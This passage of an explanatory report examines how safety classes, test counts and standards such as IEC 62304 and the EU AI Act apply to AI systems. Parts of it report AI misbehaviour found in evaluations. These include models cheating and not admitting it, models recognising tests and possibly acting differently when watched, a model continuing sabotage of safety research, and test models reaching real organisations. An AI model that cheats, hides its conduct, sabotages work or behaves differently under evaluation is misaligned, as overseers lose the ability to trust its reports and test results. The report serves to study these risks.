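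Restrictions that exist only on the label are much weaker. At the 2024 meeting, committee member Peter Elkin warned that AI models "can do a lot more than they're being tested to do" (Craven, 2024, *Generative AI*). Elkin wanted the committee to discuss banning *off-label use* (use for a purpose the FDA has not approved) or monitoring it closely. Thomas Maddox, a professor of medicine, objected that the FDA approves a product for a use and then leaves clinicians to decide how to use it, and he called dictating use "a fool's errand". If Maddox is right about what the regulator can do, the developer should either build the limit into the product or rate severity by how people will probably use the system.

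**Adding and testing external controls** suits systems whose main danger comes from the actions they can take. After the incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". It added automatic monitoring that can block an action and end a test, and it moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. It also asked outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. The changes took time, and Anthropic paused its external cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks.

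Several controls protect much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Two controls that each fail once in 100 tests would fail together once in 10,000 if they were independent. If one settings mistake disables both, they could fail together once in 100. Human checks can fail too. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. A developer that uses a control to justify a lower class should therefore test all its controls together, and repeat the test when a more capable model arrives.

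**Releasing in stages with monitoring** limits how many people a fault can reach before someone notices it. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) reports that the committee discussed an interim stage before large-scale release and recommended automated ways to track how people use the product, what false information it produces and what harm results. The developer of the depression chatbot might begin with 200 patients whose clinicians see them every week. The developer must pay for the monitoring and wait longer for income, and the first patients bear more of the risk.

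A staged release works only if problems become visible early and the developer can reverse them, and neither is certain. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, monitored an early-stage AI system through 220 runs of an accounting task, after planting errors in some of the documents. The monitors could not distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. The monitoring was still useful because it exposed one of those faults in every run. Boston and colleagues tested only one system, on artificial documents. They also warn more generally that a system with 87% average accuracy may be reliable on routine cases and unpredictable on the difficult ones where mistakes matter most.

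Rare harms may not appear among 200 patients, and some harms cannot be undone. A developer can withdraw a chatbot from its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded or weapon instructions that someone has already used. Staged release is therefore a poor way to find out whether a model enables a catastrophe, though it is a reasonable way to find common faults in a therapy chatbot.

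**Withholding the system** is the only choice that stops harm to the public from its ordinary use, but people lose the benefits. The FDA estimates that 57.8 million American adults have a mental illness, and many of them do not get consistent treatment. If the maker withholds the depression chatbot, some of them may go without help or turn to an unreviewed wellness app. Withholding also protects the public less if a competitor releases something similar.

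An unreleased system can also cause harm. One of the three models in Anthropic's July report was an internal research model that, according to Axios, the company did not intend for general release, yet it reached a real company during a test. A developer that withholds a model because it cannot bound the harm needs to apply the same caution to use by its own staff and testers, or stop running the model.

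The choice does not have to be permanent. The maker of the depression chatbot could keep the autonomous version off the market while it sells the prescription version for mild depression and follows those patients for a year. If trials then showed that patients did as well without a clinician, the maker could offer the chatbot to adults over the counter, still for mild depression only. It would then have to assess severity again, because the evidence would come from patients whom clinicians had chosen.

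## How much testing a given severity would require

If a harm affects one patient in 1,000, a trial with 200 patients has about an 82% chance of missing it (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). A standard formula gives the number of tests a developer would need to rule out a failure rate that high. A developer who relied on testing alone could combine this formula with an estimate of severity to work out how much testing a system would need.

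### The formula for failure-free testing

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of its uses. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer wants to be able to say, with confidence C, that the failure rate is below p. It therefore runs enough tests that a system failing at rate p would pass them all with a probability of at most 1 − C:

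(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is about −3, so the developer needs roughly 3/p tests without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | Failure-free tests at 99% confidence |
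|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, but ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

IEC 61508 contains similar figures in an annex that is not mandatory. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce them: at 95% confidence, a safety function that acts only on demand needs 300 failure-free demands for SIL 1 and 300,000 for SIL 4. (The standard covers generally everything except avionics and medical equipment, according to Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*.)

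A confidence of 95% means that a system failing at the stated rate would pass by luck only 5% of the time. The chance that a system that passes is safe enough can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before testing.

A system that is more reliable than required can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the developer runs 2,995 tests to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, there is about a 26% chance of at least one failure. The developer can allow for this by deciding in advance to accept one failure and running about 4.7/p tests instead of 3/p, where p is the failure rate to be ruled out. But if the developer fixes the fault, the software is a new version, and Daniels and Tudor point out that the developer then has to start counting again unless it can show that the change doesn't affect the earlier results.

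### From severity to a number of tests

Let R be the expected harm per use that a developer will tolerate, and S the harm that one failure would cause. The expected harm per use is p × S, so the developer needs p to be below R/S. At 95% confidence, the number of failure-free tests is then

n ≈ 3/p = 3S/R.

The amount of testing required is proportional to severity. Suppose a clinic tolerates an expected harm of one cent per use. If a wrong appointment reminder costs €10, the clinic needs a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 and about 3,000 tests. If a mistake puts a patient in hospital at a cost of €10,000, it needs about 3 million tests. If a mistake kills someone, and the clinic values preventing a death at €10 million, it needs about 3 billion tests.

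The medical classes stop at C, however many people could die. Wisakanto and colleagues propose a severity scale on which moving from a tragic event (about 20 deaths) to a severe one (about 700) would multiply the required tests by 34. If S has no upper limit, R/S falls to zero and no number of tests is enough.

R can differ between products. A hospital could reasonably accept more risk from a system that prevents many deaths than from one that saves its staff a few minutes. Doubling R halves the number of tests.

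A developer can also start from the number of failures it would tolerate. Suppose a health chatbot answers 10 million questions a day and its developer would accept one serious failure a year. The chatbot answers 3.65 billion questions a year, so the failure rate must be below 1 in 3.65 billion, and the developer needs about 11 billion tests. That equals three years of real use, as it would for any product with a target of one failure a year, however popular it is. At one cent per test, the tests would cost about €110 million. If people spent a minute checking each answer, the work would take about 114,000 people working full-time for a year.

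Small deployments need far fewer tests, but the number can still be large. A clinic with 15 patients on its overnight insulin system has 5,475 patient-nights a year. If the system completes 30,000 simulated nights without a serious failure, the clinic can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 nights, but that rate would still mean one serious failure about every two years. To show that such failures happen less than once a century, the clinic would need about 1.6 million failure-free simulated nights. A computer could run that many, but the reliability of the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

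### Assumptions about the tests

The formula gives the right answer only if the tests resemble real use, are independent of each other and reveal every failure. The system must also behave in tests as it does elsewhere.

Making test conditions resemble real use is difficult even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that engineers had no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If its users start it on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fails on 29 February 2020. A chatbot's environment also changes as people learn what it can do and ask it for new things, and as some look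 for ways around its safeguards.

Tests are not independent when they repeat each other. Suppose a developer writes 300 questions and rewords each one 100 times. If the model treats all versions of a question alike, the 30,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 300. Passing them all can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 10,000.

The developer also has to notice the failures. If its checkers catch only half of them, it needs twice as many tests. False alarms are also a problem when failures are rare. An automatic checker that wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 would produce more than a million false alarms in 11 billion tests. Automated checking can handle large numbers, though. When Anthropic searched its records for incidents like those in which its models had reached real organisations, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. It found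 the four known incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how often Claude would miss a subtler incident.

AI models can also make failures harder to see. UK AISI found that every model it tested attempted to cheat, meaning to reach a goal through unintended or unauthorised means. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. A check based only on whether the model had finished the task would count many of these attempts as successes.

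### Whether models behave the same way in tests

Many language models can often distinguish a test from real use, which an infusion pump cannot do. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to identify which of a set of records came from evaluations and which from real use. The set covered 413 evaluations and 333 real conversations or coding sessions. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest one tested scored highest. The same paper reports that Needham and colleagues found scores in 2025 of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

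These scores measure how well a model can recognize a test when asked directly. A model may not consider the question during an ordinary test, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition. They also assume that the models answered honestly. Some models do mention being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later.

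The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers added or removed a model's reasoning about being tested, which changed how often it took covert actions. The paper also reports that models which say they are being tested often behave more safely. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that such statements have little effect on what reasoning models do. Li and colleagues point out that recognising a test could even make a model behave worse, if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

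Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only the other 20% provide evidence about real use, so 3,000 tests provide as much evidence as 600 and can rule out failure rates above 1 in 200, rather than above 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test that offers a chance to do serious harm, more tests of the same kind won't help.

Developers cannot just discard the tests in which a model mentions being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose internals are open to researchers. All six represented the difference between tests and real use internally, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of it. The internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The models were fairly small, and the signal was modest in some of them. But the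 paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because it mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

More realistic tests are a partial remedy. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated work sessions that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research in three Anthropic models, but warned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. In later UK AISI tests that began with sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases. Failures that common take only a few dozen tests to find, even if some of the tests look artificial. A low measured rate is harder to trust, because it could mean either that the model behaves safely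 or that it recognised the test.

### The limits engineers found in the 1990s

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of very low failure rates long before language models existed. A common target for critical aircraft equipment is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years at that rate, so the target is not unreasonable.

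*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would have to be tested for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it first failed. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

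Finding and fixing faults along the way doesn't shorten the work enough. The faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and later ones take longer to find and matter less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and the ratio had risen to 70 after 130 failures.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. A developer that uses several language models to check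 each other should expect the same problem, especially if the models were trained on similar data.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that acts once a day needs about 1.3 years of testing to meet their target, and one that acts once a month needs 16 days. Language models partly fit this exception because developers can run many copies at once. The largest services already process billions of queries a day, so they might be able to run 11 billion test queries. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that when simulation takes little computing, the main doubts are whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the checker can tell right answers from wrong ones.

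### Why safety standards also prescribe how to build software

Since testing cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates, standards also specify how makers should design, write and review software. IEC 62304 does this through its safety classes. A design review can find a fault that would appear once in ten million uses, because the reviewer doesn't have to wait for the conditions that trigger it.

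However, following good development practice does not establish a failure rate. According to Daniels and Tudor, the aircraft software standard DO-178C states that developing software to a particular level does not imply a failure rate for it. In a 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini call it reasonable in principle to prescribe stricter practices for more critical software, but found little hard evidence of how much those practices help.

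A good record with a method adds surprisingly little. Suppose a company has used the same method on n products and all of them met their target. If it knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the next product will also meet the target is

(n + 1) / (n + 2),

according to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper. After ten successes, this is 11/12, or about 92%. That leaves an 8% chance of missing the target, which is a lot when a failure could kill hundreds of people. Few companies have even ten comparable AI systems whose long-term safety they have measured.

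Littlewood and Strigini conclude that, when nobody can demonstrate the required failure rate, society can accept the system with limited confidence, set a less strict target at first, or not use the system. They regard relaxing the target as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise as a technical result. They also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other authors have attributed to them, because the achievable level depends on the system and the evidence.

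As severity rises, an AI team has reason to deepen its evaluation in different ways. Going from 3,000 to 30,000 similar prompts lowers the failure rate the team can rule out by a factor of ten. Beyond that, deeper access, specialist review and more realistic settings may help more than another tenfold increase in prompts would, though there is no formula for how much.

### Searching for failures

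Random testing finds failures only at the rate they occur in ordinary use. A developer can instead search for them, for example with a program that keeps changing a prompt until the model gives a harmful answer. An hour of searching may find failures that would take a year to find by random testing. Searching suits misuse particularly well because criminals also search for weaknesses, and one reliable jailbreak matters even if ordinary users would never type it.

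However, a search does not measure how often a failure happens. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice. It can also miss common ones if it looks in the wrong place or gets stuck before finding the worst prompt. A search that finds nothing is therefore reassuring only if the developer has reason to think it would have found a failure in an unsafe model. The developer could check this by planting a known weakness in a copy of the model and seeing whether the testers find it.

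Searching for failures can also make tests look less like real use. UK AISI sees developing search methods that keep tests realistic as a key next step.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues try to learn more from each test by estimating each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer when someone sends that query. Most evaluations record only whether one answer was harmful, but a query that looks safe may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts.

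The method uses the ten riskiest queries in a test to predict how risky the worst query would be among many more. For an elicitation probability q, it calculates a score

ψ = −ln(−ln q).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually high and low values, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. If one query in n scores at least ψ, then approximately

ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

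where a and b are constants. The researchers estimate a and b from the ten riskiest queries and then put in a larger n.

As a simplified example, suppose that the riskiest 1% of 1,000 queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the number of queries grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, to about 2.67 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.78 for the riskiest of 100,000. That last query would produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, even though the developer might have seen no harmful answers in its test.

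Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler statistical method gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some errors were large. The method also predicted fairly well when models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, although such answers may not reflect what a model does in practice.

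The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, so they do not cover attackers who adapt or users who find new uses. They also depend on only ten queries, so they can change noticeably from one test set to another. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which is quick to compute. For harmful answers in any wording, the researchers had to sample each query 100 times or more, or at least a million answers for 10,000 queries.

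The longest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to the health chatbot's 3.65 billion queries a year would require extrapolating by a factor of more than 3 million. Forecasting is still a good way to spot risks likely to appear soon after release, and a developer can update the forecast as real use builds up. But an encouraging forecast is weak evidence about the rarest and most severe failures.

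### Counting earlier evidence

A developer usually has some evidence before testing begins, such as results from an earlier version or knowledge that a safeguard has worked well elsewhere. Bayesian statistics lets it combine the *prior* belief based on this evidence with new test results. If a million comparable uses of an earlier version went well, the developer might count them towards the 3 million tests it needs. It first has to justify treating the new version as comparable, which is difficult because retraining can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

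Littlewood and Strigini show how much the answer depends on the prior. If an observer has no useful prior knowledge and a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that it has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, an observer essentially has to believe this before testing begins.

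Doubt about the prior can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that its safeguards work and that the failure rate is one in a billion. If they do not work, the rate is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance of failure is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or 1 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Here a modest amount of testing is very useful. After 5,000 tests without a failure, the developer can almost dismiss the possibility of a rate of 1 in 1,000, and the overall chance of failure falls to about 1 in 15 million. But that calculation allows only two possible failure rates. If the developer left out a possible rate of 1 in 50,000, the tests would do little to rule it out and the result would be far too optimistic.

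Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) note that more supporting evidence should raise confidence in a claimed failure rate but will rarely remove all doubt. Barrett and colleagues suggest getting the probabilities for safety cases from a panel of language models acting as experts. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, though the panel could consistently give wrong ones.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) suggest that evidence of good development practice could also support a claim that the software has no faults. That claim may be believable for a small program that shuts down a reactor, but it is much harder to believe of a language model that regularly makes ordinary mistakes.

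### Harm with a heavy tail

So far S has been a single number, but one kind of failure can cause anything from a nuisance to a disaster. A developer could use the average harm per failure, but that average may not exist if the distribution of harm is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme outcomes are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Daniels and Tudor mention that models of share prices based on the normal distribution underestimate the chance of a crash.

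The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that limited data leave people uncertain about how quickly the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall. If those probabilities fall more slowly than the losses grow, the expected loss is infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot determine how much to spend on prevention.

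William Nordhaus replied that the result needs special assumptions, including that the loss of welfare grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck also argued that a limit on that loss makes the expected loss finite. Weitzman answered that the result then depends heavily on a limit that nobody knows how to set.

An example using deaths suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose every failure kills at least one person, and each tenfold increase in the death toll makes a failure at least that deadly ten times less likely. With no upper limit on the death toll, the average number of deaths per failure is infinite. With a limit of 8 billion, roughly the world's population, the average is only about 24. But if each tenfold increase makes a failure at least that deadly only about three times less likely, the average with the same limit is about 180,000.

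The formula 3S/R would require about 7,500 times as many tests in one of those two cases as in the other. Running more tests on the model would do little to show which case is right, because the size of a disaster depends mostly on what the system can reach and how quickly people can stop it.

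## Whether risk classes work in practice and who assigns them

Evidence that safety classes lead to safer products could give developers a reason to trust them, even if they cannot calculate how much testing a system needs. Medical device makers have used the IEC 62304 classes since 2006, which should be long enough to produce such evidence, but no published study appears to compare injuries, recalls or defects across classes A, B and C. The nearest evidence comes from aircraft software and from recalls of medical devices that contain AI.

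### Evidence from aircraft software

DO-178B, the 1992 standard that preceded DO-178C, sorts aircraft software into five levels. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level E is for software whose failure would not affect the aircraft's operation. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found no public evidence of how many defects remain in level A software, or of any difference between the five levels. At the time, more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner on a passenger flight to a software failure. (The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down, came in 2018 and 2019.)

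A good safety record is weak evidence that a safety standard produced it. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2015), reported on a workshop they organised in May 2014 about how to test software safety standards. A related paper of theirs, *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, says that "there is little compelling evidence of the overall efficacy of these standards". Careful developers may follow a standard and build safe software, but they might have built safe software without it. The standards' effect is hard to measure because accidents are rare, the standards have changed over the years, and some assessors are more lenient than others. A standard that suited older aircraft may work less well for more complex or autonomous systems, so even a proven success in aviation might not carry over to AI.

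People also disagree about what it means for a standard to work. According to Graydon and Holloway, a standard might reduce doubt about how software will behave, prevent particular mistakes, keep out incompetent developers, or give certifiers the power to demand changes. An AI safety class could help in the last way even if its extra tests found few faults, because a reviewer could refuse to approve a release until the developer fixed a known problem.

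One comparison of two levels exists, but engineers dispute it. In 2003 Andy German published an analysis of the software in the C-130J, a military transport plane. Analysts had examined the code without running it, and German reported no significant difference between the rates of anomalies in level A and level B software. Even if this result is correct, it doesn't count heavily against graded effort, because the two levels require similar work. In DO-178C, level A has only two more objectives than level B, while level D has far fewer. Comparing A with D would be a much better test of whether graded effort makes a difference.

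Daniels quoted German's result in 2014 but rejected it five years later. Daniels (2019) explained in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that he had worked on the analysis and that, because of time pressure, the analysts had examined the code before anyone tested it. They had also counted every defect, including spelling mistakes in the documentation. Chapman (2019), also in *Thorough Test Suite?*, asked whether this was true of all the code or only of the parts Daniels had seen, and whether German had compared those parts. German's result is therefore poor evidence for either side.

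The worst program in that analysis had one anomaly for every two lines of code. According to Daniels, the engineer responsible for approving it rejected it, and Lockheed, the plane's maker, eventually bought a replacement from another supplier. In this one case, an outside check kept bad software out of an aircraft.

Daniels also points out that in most computer-related incidents with airliners, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. More verification against those requirements would not have helped. An AI safety class that required only more tests against a written specification would have the same weakness.

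### An experiment nobody seems to have run

Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argues that researchers cannot judge these standards by how much they reduce faults or failures, because safety-critical software should have almost none to count. Researchers would need to test the standards more indirectly.

Daniels proposed an experiment that avoids waiting for accidents. One team would verify an existing open-source program to level D. A second team would verify the same program to level C, then do the additional work for level B and then level A. The researchers would record how many defects each stage found and how much effort it took. No later study appears to have run this experiment.

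An AI developer could run a similar experiment more easily, because it can copy a product and plant faults in the copy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the clinic from the earlier examples plants 40 faults in a copy of its message-ranking system. One team follows the class A plan and finds 14 of them in 5 days. Another team follows the class B plan and finds 30 in 35 days, then continues to class C and has found 32 after 60 days. The second team would have found only two more faults in the last 25 days, so the clinic would have good reason to redesign its class C tests before running them again.

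Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, and the experiment would not show how many patients the extra testing protects. The clinic would still learn more from it than from any published study of safety classes.

### Recalls of medical devices that contain AI

Researchers studying how AI devices perform after release mostly rely on recalls, because there is little direct evidence of patient outcomes. The FDA had cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices by 2026, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Most reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires showing substantial equivalence to an existing device but does not require a trial on new patients.

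In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 article in JAMA Health Forum, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the recalls. Makers began 79 of the recalls within a year of clearance, a rate roughly double that of all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

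The researchers then looked at whether each maker had reported any clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a trial with new patients. After adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, they found that devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This supports doing some clinical validation, but offers less support for running a trial rather than using existing data. Recalled devices averaged about two recalls each with either kind of validation, compared with 3.4 when no validation was reported.

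Recalls were more strongly associated with the type of company than with validation. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, with a wide interval of 2.4 to 14.6. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Another explanation is that large companies sell more units and keep better records, so more of their faults are discovered. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

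Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later reached a weaker conclusion about validation in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and counted 43 with recalls.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

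In these raw figures, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to face a recall, but most of the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not. The uncertainty ranges, about 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%, overlap almost completely. Part of the narrowing of the gap comes from the statistical method, which is designed to pull weak effects towards zero when data are sparse.

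The study also found that makers had recalled 11 of the 38 devices for which users and makers had reported software problems. They had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems of use, such as people using the device in ways its maker had not expected. Both recall rates were far above the 4.8% for all devices. Validation is meant to catch problems of use, but IEC 62304 does not cover validation. A maker could therefore do all the work the standard requires for class C and still miss one of the most common problems among recalled AI devices.

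### Why recalls cannot isolate the effect of a class

Neither recall study recorded the software's safety class, which is usually in the manufacturer's files. Researchers cannot infer it from the official classes, because those measure other things.

| Classification | Highest label | What it rates | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 safety class | C | Harm that a software failure could cause, after external controls | The maker |
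| FDA device class | III | Risk of the whole product | The FDA |
| FDA recall class | I | Danger from a particular recalled product | The FDA |

*IEC 62304 software safety classes*, a guide from the software vendor Greenlight Guru, warns device makers not to use the device class in place of the software safety class, although high-risk devices often contain class C software.

Even a complete list of products' safety classes would not show whether the classes work, because the riskiest products get both the most testing and the most attention after release. Suppose that 10% of class C products would have a serious fault after basic testing, and that extra testing finds half of these faults. That leaves 5% with a serious fault, compared with 2% of class A products. Suppose also that hospitals notice and report 80% of the faults in class C products, where an alarm or an injured patient draws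 attention, but only 20% of those in class A products. The recall rates would then be 4% for class C and 0.4% for class A, so class C would look ten times as bad even though extra testing had halved its number of faulty products.

Ren and colleagues may have found signs of both effects. Devices ineligible for review by an outside organisation in place of the FDA, a group that includes high-risk devices, tended to have more recalls. Devices ineligible for a simplified way of reporting malfunctions tended to have fewer, which the researchers suggest is because regulators had demanded stronger evidence for them. Both estimates were also consistent with no effect. The researchers did not include risk class in their model and recommend that future studies examine it.

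A study would also need many more products. If class C work cut the share of products with a recall from 5% to 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ren and colleagues had 903 devices in total. Counting each unit sold separately would not help, because 50,000 pumps that run the same software have the same software faults.

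Changes in the rules could provide a better comparison. The 2015 amendment to IEC 62304 began requiring system testing for class A software, so researchers could in principle compare class A products from before and after it, but the amendment also changed which software qualifies as class A. The planned second edition, which would merge classes B and C, offers another chance if companies agree beforehand to share their defect records. Graydon and Holloway suggest that companies give such records to a trusted intermediary, which could remove the companies' names and pass the data to researchers.

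### How makers assign their own class

Safety classes only work if products are assigned to the right one. Under IEC 62304, the maker assigns the class and can lower it with safeguards outside the software. The maker knows the product best, but it also saves money if the class is low. The Johner Institute recommends that makers recheck the classes during the design review, but this still leaves the decision inside the company. An auditor may disagree later, but by then the maker may have finished the software without the design documents and unit tests that the higher class requires, and correcting the class will be harder for both sides.

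Frontier AI developers have even more freedom, since they choose the capability thresholds and usually decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one.

The EU AI Act leaves less discretion to the provider, because Annex III lists the sensitive uses that count as high-risk. But Article 6(3) lets a provider declare that its own listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document its reasoning and show it to the authorities if they ask.

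Suppose a city buys a tool that checks whether applicants for housing benefit have attached all the required documents. Its provider could call this a narrow procedural task and declare the tool not high-risk. That would be reasonable if a caseworker looked at every file the tool flagged. But if caseworkers routinely rejected flagged files unread, the tool would in effect be deciding who gets the benefit, even though the provider's description would still be accurate.

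The exemption in Article 6(3) remained in place after the amendment of July 2026. Gasiola and colleagues, who wrote after the amendment and cite it, still describe the exemption as a way for providers to "declassify" their systems.

The amendment also gave providers more influence over whether AI in a regulated product, such as a machine, is classed as high-risk. Such AI can be high-risk if it is a safety component. An explanatory passage in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) ties this to whether the AI has a "safety function", which depends on the purpose the provider gives it. AI intended only for user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or convenience has no safety function. A manufacturer might describe software that adjusts the speed of a cutting machine as performance optimisation, although a worker could lose a finger if the software ran the machine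 too fast. Under IEC 62304, that description would not lower the class, because the manufacturer has to consider what happens when the software fails.

The European Union gives a good reason for the change. It says the old definition was unclear and could have wrongly put some systems in the high-risk level. Without a limit like this, the makers of a coffee machine with a voice assistant might have to prepare for the same duties as the makers of an industrial robot.

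### Risk hacking

Gasiola and colleagues warn that self-assessment invites *risk hacking*, in which a provider shapes its risk estimate to get a lower class. The provider can do this without lying by choosing whichever interpretation of "probability", "severity" and their "combination" suits it, since the Act leaves these terms open.

One such reading counts only harm the provider has already seen. The provider of the benefits tool could check 50 decisions, find no wrongful refusals and report a probability of zero. The risk would then be zero too, however severe the harm. The provider would gain nothing by checking more decisions.

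A cautious assessor would use the highest failure rate consistent with the data. With no failures in 50 decisions, that rate is about 5.8% at 95% confidence. If the city handles 100,000 applications a year, it could wrongly refuse as many as 5,800. After 500 decisions without a failure, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%, or 600 wrongful refusals a year. The provider therefore gains by collecting more data, which could only hurt it under the other rule.

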